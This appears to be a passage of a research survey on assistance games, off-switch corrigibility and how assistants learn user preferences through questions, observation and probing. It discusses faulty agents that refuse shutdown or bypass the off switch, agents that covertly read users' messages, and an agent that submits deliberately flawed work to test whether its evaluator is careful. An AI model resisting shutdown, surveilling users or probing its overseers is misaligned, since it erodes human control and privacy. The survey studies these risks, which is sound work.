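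Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presented an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that the AI could end up certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out the right one. He added that if the prior narrowly missed the right goal, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would settle far from human values once more evidence was no longer worth gathering, and the AI would not then let people correct the rule. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the disagreement was about whether an AI could end up with a model of what people want that was wrong and could not be corrected.

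If Russell is right and the AI learns its overseer's preferences almost perfectly, its refusal to defer does her little harm, because the AI mostly overrules her real mistakes. But it may have read everything she ever wrote to learn those preferences. So even if the objection fails as a warning about shutdown, it describes a strong incentive for surveillance.

MIRI's AI would rather do nothing and keep observing than be switched off. Russell also asked what the problem would be if this were guaranteed to be harmless, and said the objection fails as soon as it isn't, because the AI then has a reason to let people decide. Observation is not harmless to someone who minds being watched. By Russell's reasoning, an assistant that understood this would ask permission to observe, as it would for any other action that might be unwelcome.

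### What happens when the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove an AI's incentive to obey in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward function has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Such an AI takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it values that action above the safe one for either value of $\theta$.

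Adding an off switch does not help. In the faulty AI's model, no possible $\theta$ makes shutdown the right choice, so it treats an order to shut down as the human's mistake. In 5% of all cases, the AI is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, or 2.5 averaged over all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so she expects to lose whatever she does.

If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the overseer can order the safe action and then shut down any AI that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This works until the faulty AI finds a way to bypass the point where she can press the button. Carey tries rewarding the AI for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a correctly programmed AI switch itself off. A reward equal to what the AI would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its total reward,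 but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the total. An AI trying to avoid the button can also use knowledge of when the overseer would press it, which gives it another reason to watch her.

Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem holds when the AI's reward function and prior are correct, but an off switch is meant to work when something else has gone wrong. Giving an AI the right uncertainty about everything that could matter is computationally intractable, so designers will use approximations, which may contain mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is desirable or a flaw.

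### Privacy as one of the preferences to be learned

The main defence of assistance games against the charge of intrusiveness is that a machine built to satisfy Harriet's preferences would count her dislike of being watched among them. This extends Russell's answer about autonomy. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (2025) proposes household robots that work this way. Their objective includes a penalty for loss of privacy and a weight on that penalty, and the robots learn both from each user.

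A calculation partly supports this defence. In the case above, a conclusive record is worth 2.6 more than Harriet's answer. Suppose that having her messages read harms her by 20 with probability $p$, and otherwise does her no harm. If Robbie counts this harm, reading without permission is worth $2.6 - 20p$, which is negative once $p$ passes 13%. Asking for permission first is worth $2.6(1-p)$, if asking does no harm itself and she answers correctly. This is the off-switch game again, with reading her messages as the proposed action. Asking is better than reading without permission for any $p$ above zero, so this Robbie always asks.

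Now suppose that asking first lowers the payoff by 1, because Harriet dislikes interruptions, and that $p$ is 5%. Reading without permission is worth 1.6 and asking first is worth 1.47, so Robbie reads without asking. One user in twenty then suffers a loss of 20 for a slightly better hotel room, even though Robbie weighed her privacy correctly given what it knew.

**Robbie has to learn about Harriet's dislike first.** People differ, so an average of other users' preferences may be badly wrong about Harriet. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) tested assistants that decide what personal information to share, and found that users' judgements varied widely. The researchers tried adjusting an assistant to the rater who thought the least information was necessary, but this rater's answers often went against common practice.

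An assistant can learn from Harriet's reactions only if she knows what it is doing. If Robbie reads her messages secretly, she doesn't know to object, so her silence doesn't show that she doesn't mind, and Robbie never gets the evidence that would correct its low estimate of $p$.

Learning someone's boundaries can also be intrusive. The household robots would take direct orders, such as never looking at the documents on a desk, but they would also treat the user's behaviour as a weaker, continuous signal of what the user wants. A robot has to be watching Harriet to notice that she turns a letter face down when the robot comes in.

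A user's permission to read her email does not settle what an assistant may infer from it, and she may object to the inferences as well as to the reading. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) warns that users may be uncomfortable with an assistant that seems to infer too much too soon, and recommends that the assistant improve gradually and be easy to correct.

**The model may leave privacy out.** If reading Harriet's messages does her no harm under every $\theta$ that Robbie considers possible, no evidence can convince Robbie that it does, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. When Harriet says "stop reading my messages", Robbie has to explain this some other way, perhaps as a slip or a bad mood. This is Carey's problem, with surveillance in place of the risky action.

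The formal game makes this omission easy. Robbie sees everything Harriet does at every step and cannot choose to look away. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and $\theta$, so it can include her dislike of Robbie opening a letter, which is an action, but it can include her dislike of what Robbie has concluded about her only if the designer adds Robbie's beliefs or files to the state.

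**The benefits may be large.** Over fifty bookings, detailed knowledge of Harriet's tastes could be worth 100. Even if Robbie is certain that reading her messages will do her 20 units of harm, it calculates a net gain of 80. If this is right and Harriet is rational, she will agree when Robbie asks, and there is no conflict. If she refuses, a Robbie that trusts her judgement will conclude that the true harm is above 100 and leave the messages alone, but a Robbie that is confident of its figure of 20 will conclude that she has made a mistake. So the defence requires the same conditions as the off-switch theorem, either a human who chooses well or a machine that is unsure enough of its own estimate to listen to her. Robbie is less likely to be unsure the more it has learned about her.

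Treating privacy as a preference to be learned therefore seems useful in an assistant, but a poor safeguard on its own. Some designs prevent the machine from trading obedience for other benefits. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* splits the agent's utility into deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and task reward, and ranks them so that no amount of task reward can make up for disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give shutdown instructions absolute priority over tasks. If an assistant treated "don't read that" as an order of this kind, fifty better hotel rooms would not outweigh it, but she can give the order only if she knows there is something to forbid.

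### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

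| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, she does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to 7/4, the highest they can achieve. So an assistant that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without asking her.

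Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer to her. In the example, an assistant that looked up her version number could run the code only when it was compatible, for a payoff of 2. Looking up the number raises the payoff by 1/4 and makes her approval unnecessary.

But the pair can also reach 2 if the assistant tells her which kind of code it has. She then knows everything relevant, and the assistant can always wait for her. Garber and colleagues prove the general version of this too: if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal, and if the human can pass on everything she has observed, never deferring is optimal. The two solutions have the same payoff, but only one of them leaves her in charge and requires no information about her. Where an assistant has the choice, explaining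 the situation to its overseer is therefore better for both privacy and control than studying the overseer. (Some assistants also have incentives to keep people uninformed, which is a separate problem.)

Letting the user see more, but not everything, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to wait only when it has the riskier type of code and run the other type without asking, which raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3. She can then infer the type of code from whether the assistant waits, and her better information lets her make good use of this. Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, a single extra message takes an assistant from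 always waiting to almost never waiting. Designers therefore cannot assume that hiding some facts about users from an assistant will make it more deferential, though it may still be worth doing to protect privacy.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a supervisor who may not bother to check. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the supervisor cannot see this. The grab is worth −840 to her if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. She puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$ and would approve the grab even if the robot asked. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, the robot goes ahead and the stack topples.

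The outcome is better if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she then stops the grab. The robot is also unsure of her priorities, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that she has the values given above. Even so, her understanding is worth $0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ on average. If the other type of operator would let the grab go ahead anyway, knowing her type beforehand would add $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 15$ by saving the robot some pointless questions. Most of the benefit therefore comes from her taking the warning seriously rather than from the robot knowing more about her.

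### Building assistants this way

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player builds a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the house. Each time the player or the assistant places or removes a block, the action earns one point if it is correct and loses one if it is incorrect.

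Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because guesses about an unknown house are usually wrong at first. In theory, the shared reward should have been enough to make it learn the player's goal. Even with extra help in training, it contributed only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates learning the goal from acting on it. One neural network has four outputs, which choose actions, estimate how well things are going, predict the block that belongs in each place, and predict what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to plan ahead. In tests with a simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. An assistant that plays optimally has reason to learn the person's goal without being told to,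 but this one became useful only through explicit training to predict the person's goal and behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues based the simulated players on recordings of five people in 18 building sessions, then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. With their best simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and the imitator about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

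This is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching someone work. It provides little evidence about intrusion, because the assistant could watch only the building, which the players had agreed to show it. The assistant had no access to private mail and faced no penalty for looking.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for playing such games repeatedly. In each round, the human has a preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing her action but not her preference. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, the pair's average reward reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall from this level grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the two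 share a codebook that links her actions to strategies for the assistant. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

An assistant can therefore do fairly well from open behaviour alone. It still has some incentive to look for the preference itself, because seeing it would make the problem easier by letting the assistant learn the best response to each preference separately. The algorithms also need the assistant to see the reward after each round. Outside a game, this means knowing accurately how well things turned out for the person, which may itself be private. (In Tong's model, the AI sees what happened but not how much the human valued it.) The guarantees also assume that the person's preferences don't react to what the assistant does, so they don't cover someone who starts to mind being watched after a month of it.

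How an assistant interprets what it sees also affects whether people can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take its next block either at the side or on top. She places one at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone treats this as weak evidence, because it fits both shapes. If the robot started with a probability $b$ that she wanted her actual shape, that probability is now at most $2b/(1+b)$. For $b = 0.2$ this is only a third, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would also have led to the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this outcome whenever $b$ is below a third.

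A robot that instead assumes she chose her move to inform it can tell which shape she wants from that one move. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have placed the block on top, because a block there fits only that shape. She placed it at the side, so the robot can rule that shape out. This works best if she knows that the robot is watching and how it will interpret her actions. An assistant that watches openly can therefore learn more from her than one that watches in secret, and can leave her more able to correct it.

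## How an agent chooses between asking, watching and testing

In an assistance game, Robbie learns from whatever Harriet happens to do. Many agents can also choose their evidence by asking a person something, watching her while she does other things, or doing something and seeing how she reacts.

### Picking the next question

*Active preference learning* is learning what someone wants by choosing which questions, comparisons or tests to put to them. In a standard version for robots, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, assume that a person's reward for a course of action $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles:

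$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi$ lists the features and $\omega$ is how much she cares about each. The robot doesn't know $\omega$, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and then goes round a loop:

1. Score each question it could ask by how much it expects to learn from the answer.
2. Ask the question with the highest score. Usually this means showing her two or more courses of action and letting her pick one.
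3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and return to step 1.

Planning the best whole series of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot looks only one question ahead.

The update needs an assumption about how people answer. The usual one is that they mostly pick what they like better, but slip more often when the options are close:

$$P(q = \xi_k \mid Q, \omega) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_k)}}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} e^{R(\xi)}}$$

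A person choosing between two options picks the better one about 90% of the time if it is better by 2.2 units, and picks each one half the time if they are equally good.

To score the questions, Bıyık and colleagues use expected information gain. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. The expected information gain of a question $Q$ with answer $q$ is

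$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will answer. The second is her own uncertainty when she answers, averaged over the preferences she might have. So the best questions are ones that she finds easy to answer and whose answers the robot can't predict.

Suppose Harriet is equally likely to love comfort or hate spending, and Robbie asks her to choose between a suite and a plain room. A comfort-loving Harriet picks the suite 90% of the time, and a thrifty one picks it 10% of the time. To Robbie, both choices are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. Harriet knows her own preference and could predict her choice fairly well, so the second term is 0.47 bits and Robbie gains 0.53 bits by asking. If she picks the suite, the chance that she loves comfort rises from 50% to 90%. Robbie would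 then gain only 0.21 bits from a second question of the same kind.

If Robbie instead shows her two suites that differ only in the colour of the carpet, which she doesn't care about, both terms are 1 and the gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older method, volume removal, gives its best possible score even to a question whose options are identical. They describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the possibilities in half, so the robot asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, and the user can't tell which is better. In their experiments, robots learned faster with information gain, and users found its questions easier.

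The robot also subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops asking when no question has a positive result. The penalty can reflect the time the question takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already had. With a penalty of 0.3, Robbie would ask Harriet about the suite once and then stop.

### Curiosity about facts that change nothing

Information gain counts only what an answer would reveal about the thing the agent is trying to learn. *BED-LLM* (2025), which applies information gain to questions written by language models, gives the example of an agent trying to learn someone's taste in films. The agent doesn't know which ice cream the person likes, but asking would score zero because the answer would reveal nothing about their taste in films.

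But the score counts everything in the agent's model of the person equally, including things that don't affect what the agent does. Suppose Robbie's model of Harriet also covers her politics. Robbie thinks she is equally likely to vote for either of two parties, and her vote has nothing to do with her taste in hotels. If she would answer truthfully, asking how she votes gains a full bit of information, so Robbie asks that before it asks about the suite. Knowing her vote doesn't help with the booking, whereas her answer about the suite raises the expected utility from 10 to 25, using the earlier values of +60 if she loves comfort and −40 if she hates spending.

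Penalizing questions doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 0.6 bits, Robbie stops asking about the suite but keeps asking about her vote.

The alternative is to score a question by its value of information, meaning how much the answer improves what the agent does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a robot that tries to pin down every weight wastes questions. Their method measures how closely the reward functions that would remain plausible after each possible answer agree on something the designer cares about, such as the ranking of available courses of action. It then chooses the question that leaves the most agreement. Once every plausible reward function gives the same ranking, more questions don't help, even if the robot is still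 unsure of the weights. In experiments that included a simulated assistive robot and a language task, this method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

Other researchers draw the same distinction. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner scored on information about the reward may ask for precise values in situations it already knows to avoid, whereas one scored on information about good behaviour would not. *VISTA* (2026), a method for fitting language models to a user's values from a few survey answers, picks questions by what they reveal about a chosen set of target answers. It stops asking when the best remaining question would reveal only a small fraction of what the best first question did.

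A decision-based score is clearly better for privacy when the agent has a narrow job, but it helps less when the agent is a general assistant. If Robbie also chooses Harriet's newspaper, knowing how she votes becomes useful. The more jobs Robbie has, the less the two scores differ.

### Asking, and how long the answer stays useful

The agents that Dong and colleagues tested valued each question by the task in hand. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, argue that this is too short-sighted for an assistant that serves the same person for months. They call their alternative Active Preference Acquisition. It values an unknown preference $m$ at

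$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_1(m) + g_2(m) + \dots + g_n(m)\big] - \lambda\, C_{\text{ask}}(m) - \beta\, C_{\text{risk}}(m)$$

$V$ is the prospective personalization value. Each $g_i$ is how much knowing $m$ would improve one of the $n$ remaining tasks. $C_{\text{ask}}$ is the effort of answering, and $C_{\text{risk}}$ is the *disclosure risk*, the expected harm to a person from revealing a fact. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. The person makes the effort and takes the risk once, but the benefit recurs across the remaining tasks.

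Suppose asking whether someone likes an aisle seat lowers utility by 0.15, and knowing the answer raises it by 0.05 for each flight booked. An agent that considers one booking at a time sees a net loss of 0.10 from asking, so it never asks, even if the person flies every week. Over four flights, the answer would add 0.20, so asking once would have produced a net gain of 0.05.

To find out how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built a simulated benchmark. Each artificial user has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent at the start, and a sequence of up to 20 tasks such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings. Because the simulation contains each user's true preferences, it can calculate exactly how much any answer would have helped. The 180 test users had 576 hidden preferences that were useful enough over 20 tasks to justify the burden of asking,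 and for which that burden was small enough for asking to be an option. Of these, 34.4% were worth asking about only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. An agent that valued questions by how much they helped with the current task learned 5.1% of that group, and Active Preference Acquisition learned 80.3%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because Active Preference Acquisition asks too much. A reference agent that could see the hidden answers and the future tasks acquired only 44.9% of the same preferences, and gained more from them. Over ten tasks, 39% of the facts that Active Preference Acquisition asked about were of no use, compared with 3% for the reference agent. Active Preference Acquisition asks too much partly because its forecasts of each user's future tasks worked no better than assuming that every kind of task was equally likely.

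Active Preference Acquisition still did better overall than the alternatives. The simulation scores each agent on how well it did the tasks, minus weighted penalties for asking and disclosure. Over ten tasks, Active Preference Acquisition scored 6.76, an agent that considered only the current task scored 6.66, and one that asked nothing scored 6.29. An agent that asked about everything did the tasks best, but the penalty for its 13 or so questions per user lowered its score to 4.92.

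Another agent had a language model rank the unknown facts by how much they seemed worth knowing. The benchmark includes decoys, such as a favourite colour, that look personal but never affect a task. This agent collected every hidden decoy and scored worse than the agent that asked nothing. Active Preference Acquisition collected no decoys. A language model's unaided ranking of facts about a person seems to be a poor guide to what would help that person.

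Wang and colleagues also removed each penalty from the agent's calculation while still counting it in the final score. Without the penalty for asking, the agent asked 79% more questions and did the tasks slightly better, but its score fell by 0.26. Without the penalty for disclosure, the risk from what users revealed rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while task performance barely changed. Users would therefore lose little if the agent left the extra sensitive facts alone. That is encouraging, but the simulated users refused every request for highly sensitive information, so the experiment can't show what the agent would do with, for example, facts about users' health if they were willing to share them.

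The longer an agent works with a user, the more facts about that user are worth learning. When the simulation ran for 20 tasks instead of 10, with the users unchanged, the number of hidden preferences worth asking about rose from 430 to 576. The number worth asking about only because the answers could be reused more than doubled, from 91 to 198.

This is a reason to value more facts, but not to collect them early. The reference agent acquired none of the 198 facts before the first task that called for them, because it could do equally well by waiting. Active Preference Acquisition collected 92 of them in advance. For example, an assistant deciding whether to ask about seats could consider how useful the answer would be for all future flights, but still wait to ask until somebody wants to fly.

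Facts are also more useful to an agent if they predict other facts. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user with several yes-or-no preferences. The agent gains a point for each preference it guesses correctly and loses a point for each question it asks. If there are ten preferences, all unrelated and evenly balanced, an agent that asks nothing gets five right on average. Asking about one would lose a point and gain only half a point on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If one answer reveals the other nine, a single question raises the average score from five to nine. Income, religion and state of health probably predict more of a person's choices than a preference for aisle seats does, so the most efficient question will sometimes be very personal.

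### Watching, and what a week of screenshots is worth

Now suppose the agent can learn about the aisle seat without asking, by watching its user book a flight. If its objective doesn't penalize watching, a single later use justifies it, because the gain of 0.05 is more than zero. The same reasoning makes it worth watching for all the other facts that weren't worth a question.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark can't test this, because it covers only preferences that the agent could not have worked out from what it had already seen. The best recent evidence on watching comes from Coco, a desktop assistant that Shao, Bian and colleagues built in *Deep Personalization* (2026). Coco offers help without waiting for a request, so it has to judge when its user would like some. To do this, it continuously takes screenshots and matches them with the user's mouse and keyboard actions. It discards screenshots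 nearly identical to the last one it kept.

For each batch, a language model records in long-term memory what the user has been doing, what they probably want, whether to offer help, and why. From time to time the model rereads these notes and adds general statements about the user, each linked to the notes that support it. When the user accepts or dismisses an offer, Coco uses this as feedback. It also reviews the times it made no offer for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation or getting stuck.

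Ten people used Coco for a week in their ordinary work. The screenshots, notes and memory stayed on the user's machine, where the watching model ran on a single high-end graphics card. The researchers collected only approvals, rejections and direct requests for help. They measured success by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most offers are welcome and the assistant rarely misses a time when the user wants help. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten people got no helpful suggestions.

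One researcher also looked at what Coco had learned about them. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" was often a chance to help. By the fifth, it helped when the researcher was filling in a TODO and kept quiet when they were scrolling through the document to check it. The best argument for watching is that it can reveal preferences like this one, which few people could have described in advance.

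The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco. It also counted a missed opportunity only if the user later asked for help. A separate benchmark, in which a language model played users with four different attitudes to being helped, had better controls. With one small model, the F1 score was 0.19 without adaptation and 0.48 with it. The adapted version's score fell to 0.39 when the researchers removed the record of earlier activity, so that Coco had only the latest screenshots. The unadapted model also scored 0.39 when it was given a written description of the user's attitude. So the accumulated record was useful, and adapting to behaviour worked better than reading an accurate profile. None of these comparisons included an agent that asked the user a few well-chosen questions.

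Coco's users had agreed to all this, so it was not surveillance on the definition used here. But Shao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent personalises better the more it can observe and retain, and that someone could use the same technology for surveillance. They want any deployment to require explicit, informed and revocable consent. Keeping everything on the device helps protect the recordings from companies and thieves, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the assistant itself having the information, or whose employer owns the computer. The screenshots will also include messages from friends and colleagues who haven't agreed to be recorded.

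An agent can keep studying what it has seen after its user has left. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, an agent that uses the idle time between conversations to read its stored profile of the user and past dialogue, predict what the user will need next, and prepare it. When it finds something missing or out of date in its memory, it targets that gap for further work. In tests with simulated users, this cut the user's effort by 11.7%. ProAct's stated objective subtracts penalties for interrupting people, using too much computation and making things up, but it has no penalty for learning something the user would rather keep private. ProAct mostly gathers material for tasks, such as notes for a meeting, but an agent with this objective and access to a mailbox would have no reason not to read it.

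Watching can also reduce how much an agent needs to ask. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a robot first uses demonstrations to learn roughly what a person wants, then asks questions to fill in the detail. The person gives the demonstrations on purpose, so the robot gets much of the benefit of watching without prying.

### Testing, or nudging to see what happens

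Some facts about people don't show until something provokes a reaction. An attentive driver and one looking at a phone may behave identically on a clear road. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated self-driving car a way to tell the two apart by edging towards the other driver's lane, braking slightly in front of the driver, or inching forward at a junction, and then observing the response.

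The car models how each kind of driver would respond to each move it could make. When choosing a move, it adds the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the driver to a score for its ordinary driving goals, including not crashing. Suppose that if the car does nothing, an attentive driver slows down 10% of the time and a distracted one 5%. Watching whether the driver slows then reduces the car's uncertainty by an average of 0.007 bits. If the car edges towards the driver's lane, and 90% of attentive drivers but only 20% of distracted ones slow down in response, the same observation reduces its uncertainty by an average of 0.40 bits.

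Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes concentrating on the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car that made these small moves judged their attention more accurately than one that only watched. It was also fairly careful, returning to its own lane or backing up at the junction when it found that a driver was distracted. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept this treatment, but noted that people might not always react well. They also warned that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response, in which case the test would change what it was measuring.

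Most later work is about making the tests worthwhile. In a simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that probed a human driver's preferences did better than one that learned passively. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) treats a lane change as an exchange in which each driver learns from how the other moves. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car joining a main road doesn't know whether the driver alongside will give way. Less than a second into the episode, it speeds up to find out. It has no separate reward for learning about the driver, but tests them because the expected benefit to its own merging outweighs what it loses by accelerating.

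A car also needs to know when to stop testing. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, give their car a penalty for being unsure about the other driver:

$$1 - \beta = \frac{P}{1 + P}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the car's estimate of the driver's character. (This $\beta$, which they call clarity, has nothing to do with the weight on disclosure risk above.) Cutting the variance from 1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty by 0.17. Halving it again lowers the penalty by 0.13, and the next halving by 0.09. The car therefore loses interest by degrees, without a rule that tells it when to stop. They also prove that testing can never cost the car more than a fixed multiple of the remaining penalty, apart from errors in the planning software.

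This car merged successfully in 94.6% of simulated runs and crossed a junction in 93.2%, compared with 86.6% and 84.4% for a later version of Sadigh's method. Its collision rate was just over 1%, compared with about 3%. But the penalty depends only on how unsure the car is about the driver, so it still gives the car some reason to test a driver whose temperament makes no difference to its route.

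These other drivers are not the car's overseers, but the method works on anyone whose reactions an agent can see. Sadigh and colleagues suggest using it on an overseer, by having a robot that shares control with its user commit to one goal to see whether the user objects. An assistant could do the same with Harriet by making a provisional booking for an expensive room. An agent with an *approval-based objective*, one scored by the overseer's expressed judgement, could use the method less innocently, to learn whether its evaluator is careful. Careful and careless evaluators look alike as long as the work is good, so the agent could hand in something with a small, harmless mistake and see whether anyone notices.

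Tests can improve an agent's evidence, but they can also change the behaviour being observed. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that once a vehicle talks to its driver, explains its manoeuvres and prepares them to take over, it helps produce the behaviour it observes. Earlier findings on how to judge a driver's attention may then no longer apply. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the manoeuvres that reveal a driver's intentions also make the driver more willing to yield.

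### What tips the choice

Take the Harriet who is equally likely to love comfort or hate spending. If Robbie follows evidence that is right with probability $r$, the booking is worth

$$0.5 \times 60r - 0.5 \times 40(1-r) = 50r - 20$$

minus the price of getting the evidence. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the three methods compare as follows.

| Method | How often it is right | Price | Worth to Robbie |
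|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 90% | 3 | 22 |
| Read her messages | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| Book provisionally and see if she objects | 95% | 8 | 19.5 |

Robbie asks Harriet, even though reading her messages carries no penalty. If Harriet is busy and the penalty for interrupting her rises to 6, asking is worth 19 and Robbie reads her messages instead. If the designers then add a penalty of 2 for reading, the value of reading falls from 20 to 18 and Robbie makes the provisional booking. Penalizing one intrusive method can lead the agent to use another.

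Of the burdens an agent puts on people, designers most often account for the effort of answering questions, because users complain about interruptions. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, list "interruption budgets" among the controls that such agents need. A limit on interruptions alone makes watching more attractive relative to asking, so the other controls on the list also matter, including permission ladders and ways for people to inspect what an agent remembers. People may also not reply. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the expected information from a question for the chance that a burdened respondent doesn't answer it. This is sensible in a survey, but an assistant that did the same would rate the questions people avoid as a poor source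 of information and other sources as better.

Each extra percentage point of reliability is worth half a unit to Robbie, so if Harriet's answers were right only 80% of the time, it would read her messages even at the original penalty of 3 units. Designers can partly control how reliable the answers are, since a choice between a suite and a plain room gets a more reliable answer than a choice between two similar suites. Better questions therefore protect privacy a little, because they leave Robbie with less to gain from other sources of information.

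The price of watching is almost entirely up to the designer. Harriet's time shows up in how quickly she replies and how often she switches the assistant off. If she doesn't know that Robbie is reading her messages, her dislike of it doesn't show up anywhere. (Ways of setting such a price, or of ruling some methods out, are a matter for a later section.)

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates the record of what the user has authorised from the agent's beliefs about the user. Only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change the record, so however sure Robbie becomes that Harriet wouldn't mind, it still doesn't have her permission. If acting without consent only carried a penalty in Robbie's calculations, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Asking for permission can also be valuable in itself, because the answer changes what Robbie is allowed to do.

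Much then depends on what a refusal covers. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, once a user declines to reveal something, the agent never asks about it again and has no other way to find out. A real assistant often has other ways. If Harriet won't tell Robbie her income, and a rule blocks only the question, Robbie can still estimate the figure from her receipts. Her refusal makes the receipts more useful to Robbie, because it can no longer ask her.

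## When learning about overseers leads to influencing them

When Robbie books an expensive room provisionally, it finds out whether Harriet objects. But the booking may also change what she wants, because she has now seen photographs of the bath. Whether Robbie has a reason to cause such changes depends on whether its goal counts her attitudes before it acted or afterwards.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

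A causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects, makes the difference visible. A simple version of Robbie's task looks like this:

$$\text{preferences} \to \text{feedback} \to \text{decision} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{utility}$$
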